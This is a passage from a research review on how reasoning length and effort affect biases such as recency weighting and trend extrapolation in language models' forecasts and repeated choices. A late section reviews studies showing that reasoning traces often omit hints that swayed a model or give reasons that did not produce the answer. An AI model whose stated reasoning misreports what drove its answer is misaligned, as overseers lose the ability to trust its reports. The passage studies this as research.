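Yet higher effort settings did lower the bias in Claude models in the estimation task. They also lowered bias in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in a second task, where the models had to choose at random between two leisure activities. Bias in that task meant choosing activities the model had rated highly when asked separately. The researchers chose the effort setting, so a model's first estimate cannot have determined it. These results are therefore better evidence that more reasoning can reduce a bias than any comparison of long and short traces.

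But the effort setting may do more than lengthen the trace. In the second task, when Claude Opus 4.8 had no tools, it wrote a trace for 66% of answers at low effort and 99% at maximum effort. Answers with and without a trace were about equally biased, so something other than the written reasoning may have reduced the bias. Both tasks also involve a preferred outcome, which a model can notice and set aside, whereas a model that extends a trend may have no preference about where the series goes.

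Other research confirms that a quick first answer can affect how long a model reasons. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang and colleagues (2026) inserted biased first guesses and found that the amount of excess reasoning changed accordingly. In a character-counting task, reasoning traces were 21% to 32% longer, depending on the model, for the half of cases where the model's immediate answer deviated more.

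Even the order of the options can affect how long a model reasons. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models judged pairs of research designs, one original and one altered. Several models wrote longer traces and were less confident when the original came second, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders.

Longer reasoning can also accompany more bias. In *BiasTrace* (2026), longer reasoning traces from Qwen3 models were more likely to end in a biased answer. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that longer reasoning tended to precede wrong answers on tests of social bias, but the correlations were only between −0.15 and −0.23. Length would account for about 2% to 5% of the variation in correctness. Difficult questions could produce this pattern by making the model both write more and answer worse.

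Longer reasoning could accompany either less or more extrapolation in forecasts without causing the difference. A model that rechecks its first guess might reason for longer and extrapolate less. A model that fits a curve might also need a long trace, but extrapolate more.

### When written reasoning increases a bias

In some experiments, asking for reasoning strengthened an existing bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the list. It tested four small models on the same kinds of choices, with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning first. A score of zero means no bias, and the sign shows which position the model chose more often.

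| Model | Position bias without reasoning | Position bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

The bias became larger in all four models and changed direction in Qwen3 8B. Reasoning also made the models' choices less random in general, which may have made a slight existing preference show up more strongly. Less randomness can't explain the reversal in Qwen3 8B, where reasoning must have introduced a new preference.

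*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) tracked models' confidence on matched pairs of prompts at successive points in their reasoning. When the two prompts ended with different answers, the gap in confidence widened as the reasoning went on. When they ended with the same answer, the gap stayed near zero. The paper's explanation is that thinking makes a model more confident in whichever answer it is already moving towards. Some of the widening is due to sorting the pairs by their final answers, since pairs that end with different answers must have a gap by the end. A model could become more certain in the same way whether it was leaning towards continuing a trend or towards the average.

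Reasoning does not always worsen a position bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning models' performance on questions about several documents depended less on where the relevant document was in the prompt. This is a different bias from favouring an answer because of its place in a list. The paper also compared different models, so their training may explain the result.

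### Inferring a hidden rule

Forecasting a series requires a model to work out what process produced it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, where they showed eight models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked for the rules. Some rules were ordinary, and others were unusual ones the researchers had invented, such as a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

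Most models identified the ordinary rules more than 90% of the time. On the invented rules, the four reasoning models did consistently worse than the four non-reasoning models. For one invented chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time.

The comparison used different models, rather than the same model with and without reasoning. The DeepSeek reasoning model was a 32-billion-parameter version, much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and Grok-2 was compared with Grok-3 Mini. The reasoning models may have done worse partly because several of them were smaller. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also judged whether each answer matched the true rule.

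Jin and colleagues explain the failures with a simple model in which each step of reasoning changes the error in the current belief:

eₖ = (1 − γαₖ)·eₖ₋₁ + γεₖ

Here eₖ is the error after step k, γ is how far the model moves at each step, and εₖ is random noise. The term αₖ describes how well the step addresses the error, and is positive when the step is useful and negative when it is misleading.

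In the running example, the best forecast is 102, and a model that starts from the latest value of 110 has an error of 8. If γα is 0.5 and there is no noise, each step halves the error, to 4, then 2, then 1. If the model instead uses its steps to work out how fast the series is rising, α may be negative. With γα at −0.25, the error grows to 10 and then 12.5, and the forecast rises to 114.5.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the expected error first falls and then rises as reasoning continues, so some length is best. But this pattern requires later steps to be worse than earlier ones. If the steps are independent and equally good on average, each change in the expected squared error is a fixed multiple of the change before it, so the error either keeps falling towards a floor or keeps rising.

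Their analysis of the mistakes also suggests that length was seldom the main problem. Reasoning for too long or too short accounted for only 1% to 8% of failures, depending on the game and the model. Unsuitable arithmetic, such as treating card suits as numbers, accounted for the most, at 40% to 61%. Another 10% to 29% came from generalizing from a few examples without checking the rule against the rest.

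The first kind of mistake may matter less in forecasting, because arithmetic is suitable for a numerical series. The second is closer to heuristic extrapolation. A model makes this mistake when it fits a curve to the last three prices and never tests it on earlier ones. A longer trace would help only if the model used it to check the curve.

The remedies that Jin and colleagues tried fit this reading. Limiting answers to 1,000 tokens improved results moderately. They also gave the models worked examples and a fixed procedure of identifying the pieces or cards, proposing rules and checking them against further cases. Combining all three remedies usually worked best, and in most games it made the reasoning models outperform the non-reasoning ones.

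Limiting reasoning has helped in other tasks too. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people believe or intend. The models failed more often when they reasoned longer, and restricting their thinking tokens reduced the failures. Moderate reasoning did best. But whether a limit helps depends on the kind of question. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant but sometimes led them to abandon a correct first answer about physics.

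The study of beliefs and intentions also found that models often worked backwards from the listed answers, looking for reasons to support one of them. More thinking does not necessarily remove this shortcut, but making models reach their own answer before matching it to the list countered it. Models could take the same shortcut on the market question that Chen and colleagues asked, which had three possible answers (up, level and down).

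## Repeated choices with feedback

In most of the forecasting tests, a model's predictions did not affect the data it received. Someone who chooses repeatedly between options, however, usually learns only about the option they pick, so each choice affects what they know for the next one. They may stop looking for a better option after one good result, or never return to the best option because it once turned out badly.

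Researchers study this with bandit tasks, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and tries to earn as much as possible. Suppose option A always pays 5 points, while option B pays 10 points 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. B is better because it pays 6 on average. A player who tries both and then always picks the option with the higher last payoff will stay with B only until it first pays nothing, which takes 2.5 tries on average. The player then goes back to A and never leaves, because A keeps paying 5 and B's last payoff remains 0.

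That player gets stuck by giving recent payoffs more weight, but a player with a perfect memory can get stuck too. Someone who averages all of B's payoffs and leaves B once the average drops below 5 will end up choosing A permanently two-thirds of the time. This is greed, always choosing what looks best so far without checking the alternatives. It differs from repetition, which is choosing an option because one chose it before, regardless of its payoff.

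Showing the player both payoffs after every round distinguishes recency weighting from greed. The greedy player would see B's average settle near 6 and choose B, while the player who gives recent rounds more weight would still choose A 40% of the time. Only recency weighting is a form of heuristic extrapolation, so studies of greed or repetition provide less direct evidence on this report's question.

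### The pull of the last payoff

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people each choose between two options for 100 rounds, and showed them both options' payoffs after every choice. In one version of the test, every prompt listed the whole history, so the models could have calculated each option's average payoff.

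The table shows how often choices in that version matched the option that had just paid more. The figures in brackets show how often someone would match it by chance if they chose B at the same overall rate but ignored the last round.

| Option A | Option B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 (90% of rounds) or −10 | 98% (82%) | 81% (69%) | 67% (67%) |
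| Always 0 | −1 (90% of rounds) or 10 | 76% (64%) | 93% (77%) | 69% (68%) |
| 6 or 0, equally often | 9 when A pays 0, otherwise 0 | 87% (50%) | 88% (50%) | 58% (50%) |

Both models chose the option that had paid more in the last round far more often than expected by chance, while people barely favored it in the first two tasks. Earlier rounds had little effect on the models' choices. In the third task, the models chose B only 50% to 55% of the time two rounds after it had paid more.

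This tendency leads to worse choices when a rare payoff matters. In the first task, B loses 0.1 points per round on average, but someone who looks only at the latest round nearly always sees it win. GPT-4o mini chose B 90% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Flash 74%. People chose it 71% of the time, but apparently for another reason. Their response to a large loss was weakest three rounds after it happened and then grew again, which Horowitz and Plonsky attribute to a search for patterns in the sequence. The models reacted strongly in the next round, but after that the loss had almost no effect on their choices.

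This is clear evidence of recency weighting in repeated choices, but Horowitz and Plonsky did not test whether reasoning changes that weighting. They required single-character answers, so the results describe the immediate choices of two small chat models.

Stock ordering is another test of recency weighting. In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders newspapers before knowing how many people will want one, and unsold copies are worthless. If a copy costs 3 and sells for 12, the best order has a (12 − 3)/12, or 75%, chance of meeting demand. When demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the best order is 75 copies every day, whatever yesterday's demand was. Moving the order towards yesterday's demand, known as demand-chasing, is recency weighting because yesterday's demand adds nothing to what the seller already knows about today's.

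Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B over many rounds and report much stronger demand-chasing than in people. The models' ordering biases persisted even when the researchers supplied the formula for the best order. Overall, GPT-4's orders were furthest from the best ones, while GPT-4o's were close to them. The researchers attribute GPT-4's poorer results to overthinking. This is weak evidence that reasoning strengthens recency weighting, because neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4o is a reasoning model and the explanation rests on a comparison between different models.

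### Reasoning and the weight of older evidence

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) varied reasoning and measured recency weighting. Players face four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time it is pressed, and the other three show red or green equally often. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must name the button that favours red. The presses earn nothing, so the task separates gathering evidence from using it.

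The order of the colours should not matter. If a player has pressed only one button and seen three reds and one green, the chance that the button favours red is 28%, whether the green came first or last. A player who gives more weight to recent colours would put the chance lower if the green came last.

To measure this, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a memory parameter β to each player's choices. When β is positive, evidence from k rounds ago has a weight of

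e^(−βk)

relative to the latest evidence. If β is 0.2, a result from five rounds ago counts 37% as much as the latest one. If β is zero, everything counts equally, and if it is negative, the earliest evidence counts most.

Guiomar and colleagues ran eight reasoning models at low and high effort. High effort generally brought β closer to zero, whether a model had given too much weight to recent feedback or to early feedback. This comparison between effort settings of the same model supports the view that reasoning corrects recency weighting. It also shows that models don't always overweight recent feedback at low effort. In one game the researchers examined closely, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b kept choosing its early favourite at low effort after the evidence had turned against it, but switched at high effort.

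There are two reasons for caution about this result. At low effort, some models barely used the evidence and chose almost at random, which makes their β hard to estimate. The shift in β may also explain only a small part of the improvement. Guiomar and colleagues separately estimated how decisively each player acted on the evidence it had accumulated, and this accounted for 63% of the differences between models in how well they used evidence. The overall improvement could be large. Given what GPT-5 had seen after 15 rounds, the button it named had on average a 52% chance of being the right one at low effort and an 80% chance at high effort.

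High effort improved evidence gathering much less. A perfect player would name the right button in 67.8% of games. The table splits the shortfall from that figure into two parts, in percentage points.

| Player | Lost by gathering poor evidence | Lost by misusing the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning models at high effort | 5.1 | 2.9 |

High effort reduced the loss from misused evidence by 10.9 points compared with low effort, but reduced the loss from poor evidence by only 3.0 points. People and models therefore reached similar scores but had opposite weaknesses.

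The best strategy in this task is greedy: always press the available button that currently looks most likely to favour red. Greed therefore doesn't explain why the models gathered evidence poorly. They strayed from this strategy more than people did, especially when their first choice was unavailable and they had to press the next most likely button. A lack of reasoning doesn't explain it either. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on the sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final decision, yet its sampling improved less than its final decisions.

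### Knowing the best option and choosing something else

When choices earn points, exploring can mean giving up points, so a model may settle too early on the option that has done best so far. *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models had 50 rounds to find the best of ten options. Without chain-of-thought, all three tried only about a quarter of the options. With a short chain-of-thought, the smallest tried 40% and the other two 65%.

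Written reasoning therefore made the models explore more, but they still settled too early. They tried few new options after about the tenth round. When there were 20 options, even the largest model tried only 45% of them.

The smallest model also strongly tended to repeat frequent choices. Schmied and colleagues gave it invented histories in which one option appeared up to 100 times, and it chose the most frequent option 96% of the time, even when the payoff was low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time and was mostly greedy instead. The repeated option was also the latest in the history, so recency may have contributed. But the smallest model's preference grew with the number of repetitions, which suggests frequency mattered too.

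The next experiment tested whether a model that works out the best choice goes on to make it. Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B to apply a standard method called the upper confidence bound, or UCB. In a common version, each option gets the score

average payoff + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the player has tried the option. The second term is a bonus for options the player knows little about, and untried options come first.

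The model identified the option with the highest score in about nine out of ten rounds. In those rounds, it chose that option only 24% of the time. In another 64% of them, it chose the best-scoring option among those it had already tried, even though it had calculated that an untried option scored highest. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

The gap is a problem for the view that reasoning corrects a bias, because Gemma 2 27B usually wrote down the right answer and then did not act on it. But the error here was greed, and a model might still act on a correct calculation about recent payoffs. Gemma 2 is also a 2024 chat model that Google did not train to reason at length.

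Much of the models' poor performance came from a lack of information. They did far better when Schmied and colleagues made them try every option once at the start, which shows they could choose sensibly after seeing some payoffs from each. Training also helped. The researchers trained the smallest model on its own written reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This raised the share of options it tried from about 40% to about 50%, and an extra reward for trying new options raised it to 70%.

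How long the model could reason during this training affected how well it did. With fewer than the usual 256 tokens per round, it did poorly, while with 512 it matched the trained 9-billion-parameter version. Because the limit applied during training, this result shows that longer reasoning helps a model learn to choose, but it doesn't show whether a finished model would choose better if it reasoned for longer.

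However, the model did not always need written reasoning to choose well. Schmied and colleagues also trained it to imitate players who used UCB, and it did about as well as UCB itself whether or not the examples included worked steps. Similarly, Gao and colleagues successfully retrained Qwen3-32B on forecasts alone.

### Payoffs that stay fixed and payoffs that drift

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used existing data from people on two bandit tasks and gave the same tasks to several models. They compared chat models with and without a prompt to think out loud, and also tested reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each player's choices were fitted with a formula that gives every option the score

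estimated payoff + φ × uncertainty + ρ × (1 if it was the last choice, otherwise 0)

A positive φ means the player seeks out uncertain options, and a positive ρ means the player tends to repeat the last choice regardless of its reward.

In the simpler task, players chose between two options with fixed average payoffs for ten rounds. The chat models sought out uncertain options less than people did. Reasoning raised this tendency (φ) to about the human level or above it, and made the models more likely to repeat their last choice, as people do. None of this affected earnings much, since players' earnings differed by roughly the amount lost to one bad choice.

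The harder task had four options and 300 rounds, and the average payoffs drifted, so it was correct to weight recent payoffs heavily. For an option that a player chooses every round, the best estimate of its current value gives about half the weight to the latest payoff.

Chat models earned much less than people in this task. Reasoning closed much of the gap, and some reasoning models beat standard bandit algorithms. But φ stayed below zero for every model, so they still avoided uncertain options, even though an option ignored for 50 rounds might have become the best one. The models also tended to commit to an option in the first 50 rounds, as if payoffs were fixed, and adjusted only later, so if anything they gave recent payoffs too little weight.

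Zhang and colleagues calculated the estimated payoffs with the same learning rule for every player, so their analysis could not easily detect a change in how much weight a model gave to its latest payoff. Their results therefore concern exploration and repetition. The evidence on the harder task is also limited, with only 15 runs per model and prompt. They classify Gemini 1.5 Flash as a reasoning model, although Google released it as an ordinary chat model. This makes the comparison between Google's models hard to interpret, but it does not affect the comparisons between prompts.

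### Staying close to earlier experiments

More recent models explored poorly in a realistic setting, and reasoning made one aspect of the problem worse. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 to design experiments. In one task, a model had to find the best recipe for a chemical reaction by choosing one each of 4 bases, 12 ligands, 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures. It could test only 50 of the 1,728 possible recipes, in ten batches of five, and each prompt listed the results so far.

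Akke and colleagues counted how many components differed between each recipe a model proposed and the most similar recipe it had already tested. The models stayed closer to their earlier recipes with reasoning on than with it off. Among the comparison methods, only directed evolution, which changes a single component of the best recipe so far, stayed closer.

Another measure estimates how willing a model is to try recipes whose results are hard to predict. On this measure, the models without reasoning were at least as cautious as directed evolution. Reasoning kept proposals closer to the history, but it may not have made the models more averse to uncertainty.

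The models did not seem to avoid exploration on purpose. In 92% of reasoning traces, there was some discussion of trying something new, and 94% of the exploratory ideas involved at least one component that appeared in the next batch. But traces that emphasized exploration more did not lead to more novel recipes. For example, a trace could include a plan to explore a new ligand, and the model could then put that ligand into its best recipe and leave the other four components unchanged.

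Akke and colleagues therefore describe the problem as a lack of ability rather than a knowing-doing gap. Gemma 2 27B had identified the right option but failed to choose it, whereas these models tried to explore but could not identify the most informative recipes. The two problems need different remedies. When the researchers added an instruction to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty, no measure of exploration improved.

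A tool that ran a statistical model and estimated the uncertainty for each recipe helped more. With it, traces that emphasized exploration tended to precede more novel batches, but the AI models still stayed closer to their history than the tool's own exploratory methods did. The link between traces and novelty grew stronger when the researchers removed the list of past results from the prompt, so that the models could learn from the data only through the tool. This may be partly because the researchers also switched off some of the filters through which the models could impose their own preferences. Removing the history did not reliably lead to better recipes.

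These findings mainly concern a kind of repetition, in which models stay near whatever is in the prompt, whether old or new. Akke and colleagues also tested for overreaction, which is closer to heuristic extrapolation. If a model's beliefs are rational, they don't predict which way the next results will move them. The researchers had another model, GPT-5 mini, estimate from the traces how likely each component was to belong to the best recipe. After the next batch, the models tended to lower their high ratings and raise their low ones, which means they had read too much into the earlier results.

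As with forecast revisions, noise alone could produce this pattern, but the overreaction remained after Akke and colleagues corrected for noise. They measured overreaction only with reasoning on, so their result shows that reasoning models overreact to new data, but not whether reasoning increases or reduces the overreaction.

### Long memories of another player

Reasoning can also make a model rely too much on distant events. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play up to 500 rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the players saw more past rounds. With chain-of-thought, gpt-oss-20b cooperated in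 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw two past rounds, and in 21% when it saw 80.

Removing chain-of-thought often reduced the damage. The most extreme case was Llama 3.3 70B in a game about trust. With 80 rounds of history, it always cooperated when it gave only a decision but cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first. The average effect was much smaller. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated almost fully with or without reasoning once they could see any history. Gemma 3 12B did better with reasoning in two games. With 80 rounds of history and no reasoning, it earned the minimum in a game about contributing to a shared pool.

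Recency weighting doesn't explain this drop in cooperation, because a model that considered only the last two rounds would play the same way however much older history it could see. To test the effect of the older rounds, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible but replaced all except the latest two with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the old betrayals had been reducing it. Carefully reviewing the whole history should improve a forecast of a stable series, but here it may let those betrayals keep affecting the model's choices.

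It's also unclear how much of the decline was a mistake. Both players would have earned more by cooperating, but betrayal can be the best reply to someone who keeps betraying. A low rate of cooperation therefore doesn't measure error the way the gap between perceived and true persistence does.

The content of the reasoning seems to matter. Liu and colleagues retrained Mistral 7B on reasoning traces about long-term consequences, all taken from the shared-pool game. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation then rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. The researchers selected traces for their reasoning, not their final decisions, but 98% of the selected traces ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned either to look ahead or simply to cooperate.

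## Whether the written reasoning shows why the model extrapolated

A reasoning trace may not record how the model actually reached its answer. Writers on this subject often use "rationalisation" to mean three different things. The invented traces below show the differences. They all concern the series used earlier, presented here as a shop's daily sales, with latest values of 104 and 110 and a best forecast of 102.

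| What the model does | Invented trace | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Argues openly from momentum | "Sales rose by 6 yesterday. The upward trend should continue, so I expect another 6." | 116 |
| Gives other reasons, while the latest value drives the forecast | "The shop has loyal customers and a good location, so sales should be a little above average." | 106 |
| Reasons correctly and ignores the result | "Sales average 100 and a fifth of any deviation carries over, which gives 102." | 110 |

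Only the trace about loyal customers is clearly a rationalisation of a forecast that came from somewhere else. The momentum argument may have produced the forecast of 116, or the model may already have been set to forecast 116 before it wrote any reasoning. The correct calculation can't be a defence of 110, because it doesn't support that number. Gemma 2 27B made the same kind of error when it worked out which option to try and then chose another.

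A reader can spot the momentum argument and the ignored calculation by comparing the trace with the forecast. A reader has no reason to suspect the explanation about loyal customers until someone changes the latest value to 90, and the model forecasts 94 and cites strong competition instead.

### Explanations of market forecasts

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its 438 forecasts of the American stock market, then used a second prompt to condense the explanations into one summary. According to the summary, the main reason for the forecasts was a run of recent positive returns, which GPT-4o took as a sign of upward momentum. The summary included nothing about returns falling back towards their average. This looks like an explicit momentum argument, and it is consistent with GPT-4o's heavy weighting of recent months.

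The summary is weak evidence, though. In the second prompt, Chen and colleagues asked for the most significant reason, so the summary could have left out explanations that mentioned reversal. They also give no counts. GPT-4o's answers averaged 0.37 on a scale from −1 (down) to 1 (up), so it did not always predict a rise, and the summary barely covers its other forecasts.

Chen and colleagues also don't state whether GPT-4o wrote each explanation before or after its answer. An explanation written afterwards can't have caused the answer. It might still describe the cause correctly, but GPT-4o could have written it without knowing how it reached the answer. Someone who saw only the twelve returns and the answer "up" would probably guess that recent gains were the reason, and GPT-4o could make the same guess by rereading the prompt and its answer. Researchers could test this by telling GPT-4o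 that it had answered "down" when it hadn't. If it explained that answer just as fluently, as people did when they justified whichever card solution Evans and Wason gave them, its explanations would be poor evidence of how it reaches its answers.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that in some cases the model had made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support a given answer, and nothing in the text revealed this.

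Explanations can still accurately describe how a model made its forecast. In *In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (2025), a model's explanations of its forecasts centred on the latest values, as they would if the model weighted recent values more heavily and reported this accurately. Checking whether such explanations are accurate requires a separate measure of how much each value affected the forecast. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares explanations with such a measure for financial classification tasks such as predicting bankruptcy, and the regressions by Chen and colleagues could provide one for market forecasts.

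In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, the models had to write their reasoning before giving their forecasts, so the reasoning could have influenced the forecasts. Around the peak of one price bubble, GPT-3.5 agents wrote that they expected the upward trend to continue. This matched their behaviour, as they followed trends even more strongly than people did in markets where high forecasts raised the price.

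As the bubble ended, the agents' written reasoning stopped matching their forecasts. One agent forecast a price 2.5 euros lower than in the period before, while writing that it expected a further rise. That forecast was enough to stop the price from growing. The paper attributes the mismatch to random noise from the high sampling temperature. This is plausible for one agent in one period, but less convincing two periods later, when the agents' forecasts had begun to fall even though their reasoning was still generally optimistic. The agents may have based their forecasts on the latest price and their written reasoning on the older trend.

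One period later, one agent wrote that a slight fall would give way to a rebound, and another wrote that the fall would continue, though both had seen the same prices. If a model can use the same data to explain a forecast in either direction, an explanation that fits the forecast is weak evidence of what produced it.

### Correct probabilities and poor choices

An experiment on investment choices comes closer to the case of the ignored calculation. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond that always pays $3 and a stock that either pays $10 or loses $10. A good stock has a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad one has a 25% chance. Before each choice, the model saw an image and described the memories it brought to mind. Zheng told the model that the image had nothing to do with the investment. After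 each choice, the model saw how the stock had done and estimated the probability p that it was a good one.

Given p, the stock pays $10 with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, so its average payoff is 10p − 5 dollars. To maximize its average payoff, a model should therefore choose the stock only when p is above 0.8.

Zheng sorted the images into ten groups, from most negative to most positive. Moving up one group raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points, which Zheng multiplies by ten to get the headline figure of 16.8. The lowest and highest groups are nine steps apart, so the difference between them is about 15 points. Moving up one group changed the stated probability by about 0.03 points, and the stated probabilities stayed close to the correct ones.

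The contrast between beliefs and choices is less sharp than these figures suggest. In the main experiment, the models gave their probabilities only after they had chosen and seen a new payoff. When Zheng asked for the probabilities right after showing the image, the images had a small but statistically significant effect on them too. The images also explain only part of the mismatch, because a large gap between stated probabilities and choices remained when Zheng removed the images. The gap also remained when the prompt told the models to base the choice on their stated probability alone.

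The text the models wrote about an image seems to have mattered more than the image itself. Among runs with the same image, a model was more likely to choose the stock when it had recalled happier memories. Once Zheng accounted for the mood of the memories, the image's positivity had no significant effect. This is a correlation, but it suggests that irrelevant text a model has just written can sway its decision.

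Zheng concludes that stronger reasoning ability weakens the effect, because the images influenced the GPT-5 models less than the older ones. But the models had to reply with a single word, so there was no written reasoning to examine, and the GPT-5 models differ from the older ones in much more than reasoning. A separate test compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o with chain-of-thought and o1 on lotteries and on sure payments that required the same arithmetic. With or without chain-of-thought, GPT-4o made typical human errors on both the lotteries and the sure payments, while o1 was close to correct.

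None of this measures extrapolation, because an image is not a recent observation. The models did choose the stock more often after it had just paid well, but a good payoff is evidence that the stock is good.

### Whether models mention what moved them

Most research on whether traces are faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the answer, uses planted hints. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether it acknowledges the hint in its trace. In the best-known study, Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged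 it.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 don't hold for reasoning models in general. The rates also depend on the classification method, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an explanation in the answer may omit a cue that the model discussed in its trace.

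*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models' written reasoning is sometimes unfaithful even on ordinary questions without planted hints. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

Models acknowledge some influences more readily than others. Young cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics. When their answers followed a preference, all 15 models recorded the decision to follow it less often if they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than if a summary stated it. They also recorded that decision less often if the information came from a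 tool rather than the user's message.

A high final value in a series is more like the unstated preference, because nothing in the prompt tells the model to follow it. If the same pattern holds for numbers, models will often extrapolate without recording it in their traces. More reasoning may not fix this. Higher effort made two gpt-oss models less likely to follow a preference without recording it, but made no clear difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gema and colleagues stress that they measured what the models recorded in their traces, not whether the traces caused the answers.

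A model that forecasts the shop's sales should discuss yesterday's figure, because it is evidence. Judging a forecast's written reasoning therefore takes more than checking whether it mentions the figure. The reasoning is misleading only if it misstates how much weight the model gave the figure.

Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *TimeLitmus*. They gave ten models pairs of questions that combined a recent series with a news event. Within each pair, they changed either the series or the event so that the correct prediction changed too. When they changed the traffic data before a road accident, most models cited the relevant feature of the data in over 90% of pairs. But both predictions were right in fewer than 22% of the pairs where a model cited it. Some of these failures are plain errors, since a model that reacts in the right direction but by the wrong amount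 also fails.

One of their examples is a real case similar to the ignored calculation. MiniMax-M3 was given a share price that had fallen from 100 to 89.8 over 30 days, once with news of an analyst's downgrade and once with news of an upgrade. It correctly described the upgrade as positive but predicted a strong fall both times. Extrapolating from the earlier decline would produce that answer, but so would a general bias towards pessimistic predictions.

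However, the results on financial data don't show that models generally follow trends too much. When Gong and colleagues changed the price history and kept the news fixed, all ten models got both predictions right less often than their accuracy on each one separately would imply. This happens when a model tends to give the same answer to both versions, so the models may have paid too little attention to recent prices in these questions. On a matched sample, people got both predictions right in 53.3% of pairs, compared with 20% for the best model.

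In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a model several articles for each question about a news event, then deleted one article at a time. The model was a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast. In 460 cases, deleting an article moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt.

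That figure is approximate. Each probability was an average of only three answers, so some movements may have been due to chance. The researchers also measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters, which could miss a small but important edit, such as a different number. When they added a misleading article instead, the model usually accepted its claims and cited it openly. It adopted the false evidence without mentioning it on only 2.5% of questions. Models may be better at reporting something striking in the prompt than how much an ordinary piece of evidence mattered.

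### Changing the latest observation

Experiments can show more about why a model extrapolated than reading its traces can. The simplest experiment is to change only the last value of the series and compare the forecasts and traces before and after. The table shows what happens in the shop example when the last value is 90 instead of 110 and the previous value stays at 104.

| Forecasting rule | Forecast after 110 | Forecast after 90 | Difference |
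|---|---|---|---|
| Best forecast | 102 | 98 | 4 |
| Perceived persistence of 0.6 | 106 | 94 | 12 |
| Repeat the latest value | 110 | 90 | 20 |
| Repeat the latest change | 116 | 76 | 40 |

A difference well above 4 between the two answers shows that the latest value has too much influence, whatever the written reasoning says. If the reasoning is based on a rise in one trace and a fall in the other, it is at least consistent with the answers. If it mentions loyal customers both times, or loyal customers in one trace and strong competition in the other, the stated reasons probably hide the influence of the latest value. If the model's calculations give 102 and 98 but its answers are 110 and 90, the answers don't follow from the calculations.

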